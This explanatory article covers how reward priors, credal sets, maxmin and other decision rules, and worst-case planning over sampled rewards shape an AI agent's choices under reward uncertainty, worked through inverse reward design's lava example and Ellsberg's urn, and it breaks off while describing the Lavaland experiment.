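# Sets of priors, worst-case reasoning and infra-Bayesianism as alternatives to a single reward prior

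## What is a reward prior, and when does it decide what an agent does?

A reward prior is the probability an artificial agent gives to each candidate reward function before it sees any evidence of what its designer wants. The idea comes from AI research in which an agent treats its written objective as a clue to a goal it still has to infer. The choice of prior usually matters little when there is plenty of evidence. In situations the designer never thought about, there may be no evidence, and the agent's behaviour then depends on probabilities that somebody picked before training, often for convenience.

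Several proposals try to reduce this dependence. Imprecise probability replaces the single prior with a set of priors. Maxmin expected utility and minimax regret are rules for choosing according to some kind of worst case. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and planning based on sets of beliefs. The problem these proposals address arises even with one prior and one unforeseen obstacle.

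### Rewards, policies and Bayes' rule

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents maximising a numerical score, describes a task as a Markov decision process. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. The reward function attaches a number to each state (or to each action in a state). A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation, and the return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards. Since chance affects what happens, the agent compares policies by expected value, the average of the possible returns weighted by probability. For example, a 10% chance of losing 100, with nothing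 lost otherwise, has an expected value of -10.

If the agent does not know the reward function, it also needs probabilities over reward functions, starting with the reward prior. For each candidate, it computes the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that candidate were the true reward function. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the reward posterior. If the evidence is three times as probable under one candidate as under another, the odds between them triple in favor of the first. The trouble with reward priors comes from evidence that is equally probable under both, which leaves the odds unchanged.

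### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to apply Bayes' rule to the reward function that a designer writes down. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. With grass and dirt in mind, she writes a reward function that works well on both, but the robot later encounters lava. If the robot follows the written reward literally, it may drive into the lava, because Alice gave lava no penalty or because the reward function assigns it an arbitrary value.

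In inverse reward design the written reward (the "proxy") is an observation about the intended one, and the robot interprets it in the light of the environment Alice was designing for. The model assumes that rewards are linear. Each trajectory has a list of features, such as the number of grass cells and lava cells it enters, and its reward is the sum of those features multiplied by weights. The likelihood of the proxy weights is

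$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}$$

where

- $\tilde w$ is the list of weights Alice wrote, and $w^*$ is the list she really wants;
- $\tilde M$ is the training environment;
- $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ is the average feature counts of the trajectories that the robot would follow in $\tilde M$ if it pursued $\tilde w$, so $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ is how much Alice would truly value that behaviour;
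- $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards;
- $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the numerator over every proxy she could have written, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

This makes Alice a noisily optimal designer, meaning she tends to write rewards that produce behaviour she likes but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose her true weight on grass is -1, and two proxies lead to the same behaviour except that one sends the robot over five grass cells. With $\beta = 1$, she is $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely to write the better proxy as the worse one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and at $\beta = 0$ her choice carries no information.

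The model requires a prior over $w^*$ but does not specify one, and follow-up work does the same. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that a prior over true rewards exists and that one can approximately compute the posterior. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still treats the true reward as a random variable and the written reward as a proxy for it.

### Why lava-free training leaves the lava prior alone

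The true weights consist of the lava weight $w_L$ and the other weights, $w_O$. Suppose the training environment contains no lava, so no trajectory the robot could take there touches any.

The lava count of every training trajectory is then zero. So is the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$, for every proxy Alice might have written, whatever weight that proxy puts on lava. In the numerator of the likelihood, $w_L$ is multiplied by zero and drops out. It drops out of $\tilde Z$ for the same reason, and the argument needs this second step as well: if some proxy that Alice rejected would have sent the robot through lava, her rejecting it would be evidence. The whole likelihood is therefore a function of the other weights alone, call it $\ell(w_O)$, and Bayes' rule gives

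$$P(w_L, w_O \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \ell(w_O)\,P(w_O)\,P(w_L \mid w_O).$$

Dividing by the posterior of $w_O$ leaves

$$P(w_L \mid w_O, \tilde w, \tilde M) = P(w_L \mid w_O).$$

Given the other weights, the posterior on the lava weight equals the prior. Neither better training data of the same kind nor a more careful designer (a higher $\beta$) changes this.

The condition is about which trajectories were possible in training, so it isn't enough that the robot stayed off the lava. If the training ground had a lava pit in one corner and Alice wrote a reward that steered around it, the likelihood would depend on $w_L$. Lava doesn't have to be absent from training, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features of all training trajectories by the same amount leaves the posterior unchanged, so if every route in training crossed exactly one lava cell, the robot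 would learn no more about lava than if there were none.

The same problem arises in statistics, where a parameter is called "unidentified" if different values of it predict the same data. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, states the general result that no dataset changes the prior distribution of the unidentified part given the identified part. One of his examples is an HIV survey of 787 people in which 36 test results are missing. If the analyst allows that infected people may be more or less likely to have a missing result, and puts a uniform prior on the share of positives among the missing results, the posterior for that share stays uniform however much data is collected.

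The words "given the other weights" matter because a prior can link what the data reveal to what they do not. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that data can become informative about an unidentified parameter through such a link. Suppose that, under the robot's prior, half of all designers are fussy about terrain, 10% of the fussy ones mind lava, and 1% of the rest do. The overall probability that Alice minds lava is then 5.5%. If training on grass and dirt shows that she is not fussy, the probability falls to 1%. The robot's belief about lava has changed without any lava in training, but only because of the 10% and 1% figures, which the prior assumed and the training left unchanged.

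### The lava crossing

Suppose a robot on its way to a target meets an unforeseen lava cell. Crossing the lava gives a reward of -100 if the designer minds lava and 0 if not. Taking a detour gives a reward of -4 either way. Let $p$ be the probability that the designer minds lava.

Crossing has an expected reward of $-100p$, and the detour has a reward of $-4$. An agent that maximises expected reward crosses exactly when $p < 0.04$.

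| Prior $p$ | Expected reward of crossing | Expected reward of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | -1 | -4 | cross |
| 0.04 | -4 | -4 | indifferent |
| 0.10 | -10 | -4 | detour |

Suppose two robots have the same hardware, training and written reward, but one programmer set $p$ to 0.01 and the other set it to 0.10. Neither programmer linked lava to anything else. The first robot crosses the lava and the second goes round it. By the derivation above, a million more hours of lava-free training would not change either value of $p$ or either robot's choice. Both programmers could probably defend their value as "small", and nothing in the robots' experience favours either one.

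Different priors can lead to the same action. If both programmers had chosen values above 0.04, say 0.10 and 0.60, their robots would have behaved alike despite the wide disagreement. The prior decides the action when the evidence does not bear on the question and the defensible priors fall on both sides of the threshold. The threshold is the loss from caution divided by the loss from the disaster (here 4/100), so for severe disasters it is a small probability, and people find small probabilities hard to tell apart.

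### Why a uniform prior does not settle it

A programmer who gives every candidate reward the same weight is still choosing a prior, because what counts as "the same weight" depends on how the programmer describes the candidates.

Suppose the lava cell is one metre square, and the designer minds a patch of lava if it is larger than some limit. The programmer knows only that her limit lies between nothing and a patch ten metres by ten. If he describes the limit by its area, it lies between 0 and 100 square metres, and a uniform prior gives a probability of $p = 0.01$ that it is below one square metre, so the robot crosses. If he describes the same limit by the length of the patch's side, it lies between 0 and 10 metres, and a uniform prior gives a probability of $p = 0.10$ that it is below one metre, so the robot takes the detour. The candidate reward functions are identical in both cases,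 and both priors are uniform.

This problem also occurs in practical methods. A common default for inferring rewards from demonstrations gives the reward of each state and action a uniform prior from -1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, asked what share of the resulting reward functions makes each policy optimal, and proved that in some environments the shares are unequal. A uniform prior over rewards can therefore favour some behaviours over others before the first demonstration.

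They also offer a repair. It bounds how valuable states can be and how much worse one action can be than the best one, where the default bounds the rewards themselves, and under the new prior the relevant policies do get equal shares. The repaired prior depends on the environment, however, and an appendix shows that the balance may fail in a different environment from the one it was built for. An unforeseen lava cell is a different environment in just this sense. (Lazzati and Metelli do not claim that experts' rewards really follow their prior. They use it as a mathematical tool for compromising between optimism and pessimism.)

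Statisticians have looked for rules for choosing a prior that do not depend on how the parameter is described. The best known, due to Harold Jeffreys, bases the prior on how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values, and it gives consistent answers under any change of coordinates. Training without lava provides no information about the lava weight, so the formula gives zero everywhere, which is not a usable prior. The principle of maximum entropy picks the least informative distribution, but it needs a reference measure when the parameter is continuous, and choosing one raises the same question as choosing between area and side length.

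### What the posterior mean leaves out

Once the programmer has settled on a prior, the usual next step is to maximise expected reward under the posterior, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), another follow-up to inverse reward design, does. Schwarzer and colleagues, adapting an earlier result by Ramachandran and Amir, prove that this is equivalent to planning with the average reward function as if it were certain. Expected return averages over both reward functions and trajectories, and since return is a sum of rewards, one can average each state's reward over the reward functions first and then plan with the result. Lazzati and Metelli show that judging policies by their average shortfall from the best available policy also reduces to planning with a single mean reward.

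For the lava crossing with $p = 0.03$, the mean reward of the lava cell is -3, so the robot crosses. A second robot, certain that its designer regards lava as a nuisance with a reward of exactly -3, also crosses. Their plans are identical, even though only the first robot is taking a 3% chance of a disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that planning with the mean reward ignores the uncertainty their method computes, and they planned for the worst of several sampled rewards instead.

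A defender of expected value can answer that the -100 already expresses how bad the disaster is, so penalising the spread would count it twice. That seems right if the robot must act on what it already knows. The spread becomes relevant once the robot can find out more. If both robots could ask their designers without losing any reward, the second would gain nothing, but the first would take the detour 3% of the time and cross safely otherwise, raising its expected reward from -3 to -0.12.

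The defence also relies on $p$ being trustworthy, and even the full posterior can't show whether it is. Suppose one robot's 0.03 comes from a survey of thousands of designers and another's is a programmer's default. Both robots hold the same distribution over rewards, with the same mean and spread, so a single prior can't record that only the first figure is based on evidence.

Economists face a similar problem when data cannot determine the quantity a policy depends on. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) notes that standard Bayesian analysis can then be highly sensitive to the prior, and studies the "robust Bayesian" response, which represents the decision maker's uncertainty by a set of priors. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) drops the probabilities and keeps only the feasible set, which contains every reward function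 that fits the feedback received. It notes that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from this set and treat it as the true one.

For the lava crossing, a robot could keep every value of $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10. The expected reward of crossing would then range from -10 to -1, and the detour's is -4, so crossing would be better under some priors in the set and worse under others. The robot would need a further rule for choosing, and somebody would still have to pick 0.01 and 0.10. It may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice as much as a robot with a single prior does.

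## How can an agent believe and choose with a set of probabilities?

A robot that keeps every value of $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10 holds different beliefs from one that settles on 0.05. Economists have argued for a century about whether this difference should affect decisions. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. With risk, someone knows how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. With uncertainty, the case is too unusual for anyone to form such a group. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when an agent has no grounds to assign a single probability. The robot's first lava cell fits this description, since nobody has statistics on what designers who never thought about lava would want.

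Knight thought the distinction made no difference to conduct in a single isolated case, where he wrote that a person turns an opinion into a rough probability and then treats it like any other. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage later showed how to infer such probabilities from bets. If you would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads, you treat rain as more likely than heads. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution, even when the events are unique. (Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, as reward does in the lava crossing.) On this view, Knight's uncertainty is just risk if people obey the axioms or would want to.

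### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which many reasonable people neither obey Savage's axioms nor wish to. In the best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and a winning bet pays 100.

People first choose between betting on red and black, and most prefer red. They then choose between betting on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and most prefer "black or yellow". In both cases they take the bet with a known chance of winning.

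No single prior fits these two choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be a person's probabilities for the three colours. Preferring the bet on red to the bet on black requires $r > b$. Preferring the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow requires $b + y > r + y$, and so $b > r$. The size of the prize and the person's dislike of risk don't matter, because the bets differ only in the chance of winning.

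Now suppose the person keeps every distribution that fits what they know about the urn. In each one, red has a probability of 1/3, black has a probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 33 |
| black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 33 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 67 |

Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected winnings will prefer red to black (33 against 0) and black or yellow to red or yellow (67 against 33), which is the usual pattern of choices. These preferences depend on the set of distributions, because someone who ignored probabilities and looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent among the bets, each of which can pay nothing.

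These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom which requires that a choice between two options not depend on payoffs they share. If the ball is yellow, bets on red and on black both lose, while bets on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow" both win. The two choices are otherwise the same, so a person who prefers red in the first should prefer "red or yellow" in the second. Ellsberg notes that Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted, yet Savage was among those who made the choices that violate it and stuck to them.

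Not everyone chooses this way. In a similar experiment with two urns, a small minority of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with the unknown proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the usual preference for known proportions as a robust finding, but also cites later experiments in which it was less common than people had assumed.

### Credal sets and how to update them

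A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. The lower expectation of an option $f$ is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set $C$ gives it, and the upper expectation is the largest:

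$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{P \in C} E_P(f), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{P \in C} E_P(f).$$

If $C$ contains every $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10, crossing the lava has a lower expectation of -10 and an upper expectation of -1, while the detour has a lower and upper expectation of -4. A single prior is a set with one member, so its lower and upper expectations are always equal.

Storing only an upper and a lower probability for each event, instead of the whole set, loses information about how the probabilities are related. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3. From those two intervals alone, the probability of "black or yellow" could be anything from 0 to 1. But in every distribution in the set, the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3, so the person knows that the chance of drawing one or the other is exactly 2/3.

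When new evidence arrives, the standard method is to apply Bayes' rule to each member of the set separately, dropping any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose the robot learns that its designer once fenced off a hot stove, and that she was three times as likely to do this if she minds lava. The lowest value of $p$ rises from 0.01 to about 0.03 and the highest from 0.10 to 0.25. Some members of the set still favour crossing, because they lie below the threshold of 0.04. If the evidence were five times as likely, the lowest value would be about 0.05, and every member would favour the detour. Training without lava moves none of them, for the same reason that it could not move a single prior. (A set that runs all the way from 0 to 1 causes further trouble, because ordinary evidence can't narrow it.)

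Credal sets can also represent the difference between the robot that got 0.03 from a survey and the one that got it from a programmer's default. The first could hold the single value 0.03, and the second could hold the interval from 0.01 to 0.10. However, the width of the interval is only a rough guide to the amount of evidence, because an agent with plenty of evidence may still have a wide interval if two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other.

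### What the set means

Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, who developed two of the main theories of credal sets, interpreted the sets differently. Levi, a philosopher, thought an agent with a credal set had deliberately declined to choose a single probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he held that an agent might see clearly that the evidence does not justify a definite probability, and that giving one would be arbitrary. He distinguished this agent from a person who has a definite probability but can't work out exactly what it is. The distinction matters for Ellsberg's urn because the usual choices would still be a mistake for someone who had an exact value of $b$ in mind, since no value of $b$ supports both of them.

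Levi also argued that the set should be convex. If an agent is torn between two distributions, he reasoned, any weighted average of them is a possible way to settle the conflict, and an agent who is suspending judgement shouldn't rule it out in advance. But averaging can introduce beliefs that neither side had. Suppose one programmer gives a probability of 1/3 to the designer minding lava and 1/3 to her minding mud, while another gives 2/3 to each, and both think the two are independent. In the equal average, each has a probability of 1/2, so if they were still independent, the probability that she minds both would be 1/4. Instead it is the average of 1/9 and 4/9, which is 5/18, slightly more than 1/4. A robot using the averaged distribution would therefore treat a dislike of mud as evidence of a dislike of lava, although both programmers thought the two were unrelated.

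Walley, a statistician, started from betting. De Finetti had assumed that each person has one fair price for every gamble, and would buy below that price and sell above it. Walley, following an idea by the statistician Cedric Smith, allowed the highest buying price and the lowest selling price to differ. If a ticket pays 100 when the designer minds lava, a robot with $p = 0.05$ would buy it for less than 5 and sell it for more than 5. A robot with the interval from 0.01 to 0.10 would pay at most 1, sell for at least 10, and not trade at prices in between.

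The ticket's buying price is its lower expectation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives the theorem behind this. Walley called a system of buying prices coherent if it follows from a reasonable collection of acceptable gambles. The collection must include every gamble that always wins and none that always loses. Combining two gambles in the collection, or changing the stakes of one, must also give an acceptable gamble. Buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probability distributions. This argument is close to de Finetti's for single probabilities, but without his most questionable assumption.

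Walley thought the set is, in most applications, an incomplete description of what the agent believes. On his reading, the robot's interval from 0.01 to 0.10 describes the bets the robot is currently prepared to make, and further thought might narrow the interval without any new evidence. For Levi, the interval could be a complete description of the robot's beliefs, even after further thought.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

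If every distribution in the set favours the same option, the agent can simply take it. When they disagree, as they do about the lava, it needs a further rule. The best-known one is the maxmin rule, also called maxmin expected utility, which chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. The robot with $p$ between 0.01 and 0.10 compares -10 for crossing with -4 for the detour, and it takes the detour. (It does what a robot with a single prior of 0.10 would do, which raises the suspicion that maxmin is just another way of choosing a prior.)

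Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, did for this rule what Savage had done for a single prior. Their theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in a journal in 1989, lists axioms about preferences and shows that an agent obeys them exactly when it chooses by the maxmin rule with some credal set. In symbols, there is a utility function $u$ and a non-empty, closed and convex set $C$ of distributions such that the agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$ if and only if

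$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] \;\geq\; \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(g)].$$

Most of the axioms are familiar from other theories. The agent can compare any two options, and its preferences contain no cycles. Slight changes in the chances don't cause abrupt changes in its preferences. If one option is at least as good as another in every state of the world, the agent likes it at least as much. The agent also isn't indifferent between all options, which ensures that there is only one such set $C$. The two distinctive axioms concern mixtures, in which a lottery with known chances, such as a coin toss, decides which of two options the agent gets.

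**Certainty independence** requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same fixed outcome. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of carrying out its choice and a 50% chance of being switched off for a reward of -20. The lower expectation of the detour becomes -12 and that of crossing -15, so the robot still prefers the detour. The classical independence axiom extends this requirement to mixtures with any option, including one whose value is uncertain. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the classical axiom ignores hedging, in which two uncertain options partly cancel each other's uncertainty.

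**Uncertainty aversion** requires that if the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two bets the person holds. The chance of winning is then half of $b$ plus half of $y$, which is 1/3 however the 60 balls are divided, so the lower expectation rises to 33. A person with a single prior would gain nothing from the coin, and the classical independence axiom would forbid valuing the mixture more highly. (Tossing a coin doesn't help the robot at the lava. The detour's reward is the same for every $p$, so it can't make up for a bad result from crossing.)

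The theorem derives the set from the agent's choices and allows it to be any closed, convex set. A robot that uses the maxmin rule obeys all the axioms whether its range for $p$ is 0.01 to 0.10 or 0.01 to 0.03. With the narrower range, the robot crosses, because its lower expectation for crossing is -3, which is better than -4. The axioms therefore support judging options by the worst member of the set, but they don't help a programmer decide where the set should end.

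Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect their result to statistics. If $C$ contains the distributions that a statistician considers possible, the maxmin rule is the criterion that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. (Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, is a different rule that compares each option with the best one available.)

### Other rules for the same set

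Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed in 1951 that an agent could give some weight to the best case as well. If $w$ is the weight on the lower expectation and $1-w$ is the weight on the upper, the value of crossing is

$$-10w - 1(1-w) = -1 - 9w.$$

When $w$ is below one third, this is better than -4, so the robot crosses. At $w = 1$ the rule is the same as maxmin.

The weight also accounts for the minority in Ellsberg's experiments. For the urn with 90 balls, Hurwicz's rule produces the usual choices when $w$ is above one half and the opposite choices when it is below. A robot with $w = 0.4$ would prefer the uncertain bets on the urn and still avoid the lava, because the threshold of 0.04 is nearer the lower end of the interval than the upper, so the detour is better for most values in the interval. Hurwicz's rule can therefore describe a wider range of people than maxmin, but somebody has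 to choose $w$, and two programmers who agree on the credal set might still disagree about $w$.

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, uses no such weight. It permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. When $p$ ranges from 0.01 to 0.10, crossing is best at 0.01 and the detour is best at 0.10, so the rule permits both.

Walley's rule, maximality, permits an option unless some single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Crossing is worse than the detour at $p = 0.10$ but better at $p = 0.01$, so maximality, like E-admissibility, permits both. The two rules always agree when there are only two options and the set is convex, but with three options maximality can permit more. Suppose the robot could also clip the edge of the lava, which loses 2.5 in reward in any case and another 50 if the designer minds, so its expected reward is $-2.5 - 50p$.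 Clipping beats the detour at $p = 0.01$ (-3 against -4) and beats crossing at $p = 0.10$ (-7.5 against -10), so neither alternative is better under every distribution, and maximality permits it. E-admissibility forbids it because it isn't the best option for any value of $p$. Forbidding it seems right, because tossing a coin between crossing and the detour would give $-2 - 50p$, which is always better by 0.5.

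Permitting both options is different from being indifferent between them. If two options are tied, a small improvement to one breaks the tie. But if the detour's penalty falls from 4 to 3, the threshold moves to $p = 0.03$, which is still inside the interval, so both options remain permitted. Supporters of credal sets regard this as an accurate picture of an agent that lacks the evidence to compare two options. The robot still has to move, however. Levi allowed further tests, such as comparing the worst outcomes, to choose among the permitted options. Without such a test, the choice may depend on an arbitrary detail of the program, such as which option comes first in a list.

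The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives each distribution in the set a weight. It then applies a curve to the expected values before averaging them:

$$V(f) = \sum_i \mu_i\, \phi\big(E_{p_i}(f)\big)$$

The weights $\mu_i$ sum to one and express how plausible the agent finds each distribution. The function $\phi$ describes the agent's attitude to not knowing which distribution is right. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility, with the weighted average of the distributions as the prior. If $\phi$ is concave, bad expected values count for more than good ones.

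Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.75 to $p = 0.01$ and 0.25 to $p = 0.10$. The average $p$ is 0.0325, so if $\phi$ is a straight line, the robot crosses, for an expected reward of -3.25. With the curve $\phi(x) = -e^{-0.1x}$, crossing has a value of about -1.51 and the detour about -1.49, so the robot takes the detour. The more sharply the curve bends, the closer the model comes to the maxmin rule. The model allows for degrees of caution, but the weights are themselves probabilities over priors, and an agent that had no grounds for choosing $p$ may have none for choosing the weights.

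| Rule | What it needs besides the set | $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10 | $p$ from 0.01 to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | nothing | detour | cross |
| Hurwicz | a weight on the worst case | cross if the weight is below 1/3 | cross |
| E-admissibility | nothing | either | cross |
| Maximality | nothing | either | cross |
| Smooth ambiguity | weights on the priors and a curve | depends on both | cross |

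In the last column, the robot crosses under every rule because every value of $p$ from 0.01 to 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.04 and so favors crossing. A maxmin robot crosses whenever the highest value of $p$ in its set is below that threshold, and the other values don't affect its choice.

### Is maxmin a norm of rationality?

Savage thought of his axioms as maxims that a reasonable person would want to follow on reflection. By that standard, Ellsberg's urn is good evidence for a rule like maxmin, since some people understand the sure-thing principle, see that their choices violate it, and still prefer to keep them. Maxmin also lets the agent avoid inventing a precise probability, and unlike E-admissibility it always ranks the options. If the true probability is in the set, maxmin also guarantees that the chosen option's expected reward is at least its lower expectation. A robot that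 picks $p = 0.03$ and crosses has no such guarantee. It calculates an expected reward of -3, but if the true probability is 0.10, the expected reward is -10.

How strongly Ellsberg's urn supports maxmin depends on why people choose as they do. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people bring to the experiment a sensible suspicion from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet with unknown odds may well have fixed them. A person with a single prior who suspects this would also make the usual choices. If they are right, the experiment gives little support for using maxmin in a robot facing lava, since nobody arranged the lava to beat the robot.

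The usual defence of the sure-thing principle is that an agent who breaks it will sometimes want to undo its own plans. Suppose an agent holds a bet on red or yellow, and a dealer offers to swap it for a bet on black or yellow for a small fee. A maxmin agent pays, because the lower expectation rises from 33 to 67. The dealer then draws the ball and truthfully announces that it isn't yellow. After the agent updates each distribution, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The original bet now wins only on red and has a lower expectation of 33, while the new bet wins only on black and has a lower expectation of 0. The agent therefore pays a second fee to get back the bet it started with.

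Theorists call the missing property dynamic consistency, which means an agent still wants to follow its earlier plan after learning something. Lacking it seems a more serious objection than an appeal to the sure-thing principle alone, because the agent loses money by its own standards. The objection applies to maxmin combined with member-by-member updating, though, and an agent could avoid it by committing to a plan in advance. Infra-Bayesianism avoids it by changing how the agent updates.

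In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga made a related argument using two bets on a coin of unknown bias. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, each bet alone has a lower expectation of -10, so a maxmin agent that considers them one at a time refuses both. But accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that no decision rule for credal sets could require accepting at least one of the bets, and that rational beliefs must therefore be precise.

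He later acknowledged that this was wrong. A maxmin agent that knows both offers are coming can work backwards. If it accepts the first bet, adding the second turns a possible loss of 10 into a certain gain of 5, so it would accept the second. It therefore accepts the first. The agent misses this gain only if it doesn't know about the second offer or fails to look ahead. The result is therefore less reassuring for a robot that meets unforeseen obstacles than for a gambler.

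Under maxmin, most of what the agent believes can also have no effect on its choice. In the lava crossing, a robot with every $p$ from 0 to 0.05 acts like one that is certain of 0.05, and both take the detour. If a programmer extends the first robot's set to 0.5 to be on the safe side, the lower expectation of crossing drops from -5 to -50, however implausible the new values are. To remedy this, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested in 1982 that each distribution be given a degree of reliability and that the agent consider only those above a threshold. If the robot with $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10 judged every value above 0.03 too unreliable to consider, it would cross, so its choice would depend on where the threshold was set.

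It is also hard to argue that rationality requires uncertainty aversion. The people who preferred the uncertain urn were consistent too, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable than the majority. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem assumes that the agent likes to hedge, so it can't show that an agent who doesn't is making a mistake. It is easier to argue that a designer may choose maxmin for a robot if she would rather lose 4 for certain than risk losing 100 on an unsupported guess about $p$.

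## What happens when an agent plans for the worst candidate reward?

A designer can build caution into a robot's planner. The robot keeps a list of candidate reward functions, scores each plan by its lowest reward across the candidates, and follows the plan with the highest score. This is the maxmin rule with reward functions in place of probability distributions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, where they sample the candidates, weight lists $\{w_i\}$, from the posterior.

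### Worst case by route or by step

The robot can look for the sample that is worst for its route as a whole:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory and $\phi(\xi)$ is its list of feature counts. Alternatively, the robot can take the worst sample separately at each state $s_t$ along the route and add up the results:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

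The per-step version is more cautious because a different sample can be the worst at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of mud, both unforeseen. One sample gives lava -100 and mud 0, and another gives lava 0 and mud -100. The route totals -100 under either sample, so its route-wide score is -100. Its per-step score is -200, a total that neither sample gives. If a detour scores -150, a robot using route-wide scores still crosses the lava and mud, while one using per-step scores takes the detour. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, suggest that planning per step may be too pessimistic for this reason.

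In a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the per-step version did substantially better. They suspect this is because they had only a limited number of samples. Per-step planning can use one sample in which lava is bad and another in which mud is bad, while route-wide planning needs a single sample in which everything is bad at once. Suppose there are three unforeseen terrains, each with an independent 10% chance of being bad in any given sample, and the robot draws 50 samples. Every terrain will be bad in at least one sample about 98% of the time, but all three will be bad in the same sample only about 5% of the time. The extra pessimism of the per-step version therefore makes up for samples the robot failed to draw. Per-step planning is also easier to compute, since the robot can replace each state's reward with its worst sampled value and then plan as usual.

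The lava crossing has only one unforeseen cell, so the two versions give the same result. The robot takes the detour if at least one of its $N$ samples comes from a designer who minds lava, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Samples | Chance of a detour if $p = 0.01$ | Chance of a detour if $p = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

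The choice still depends on the prior and on luck when there are few samples, but with many, the robot takes the detour for almost any $p$ above zero, even if the detour reduced the reward by 99. The threshold of 0.04, which came from weighing the loss from caution against the loss from disaster, no longer matters, and somebody has to choose the number of samples instead.

### The Lavaland experiment

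Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their planner in Lavaland, a set of simulated grid maps with four terrains: dirt, grass, lava and the target. The designer, Alice, writes a reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. Two robots then run on test maps that are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One follows the written reward literally. The other uses inverse reward design to infer a posterior over rewards and plans for the worst reward sampled from it. The researchers measured the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava cell.

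The experiment had four conditions. In the simplest, the robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, and Alice's reward gives lava an arbitrary weight. In another, the robot has two sensors that always give matching readings in training, but on the test map one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the reward literally may then head for the lava because it looks like the target.

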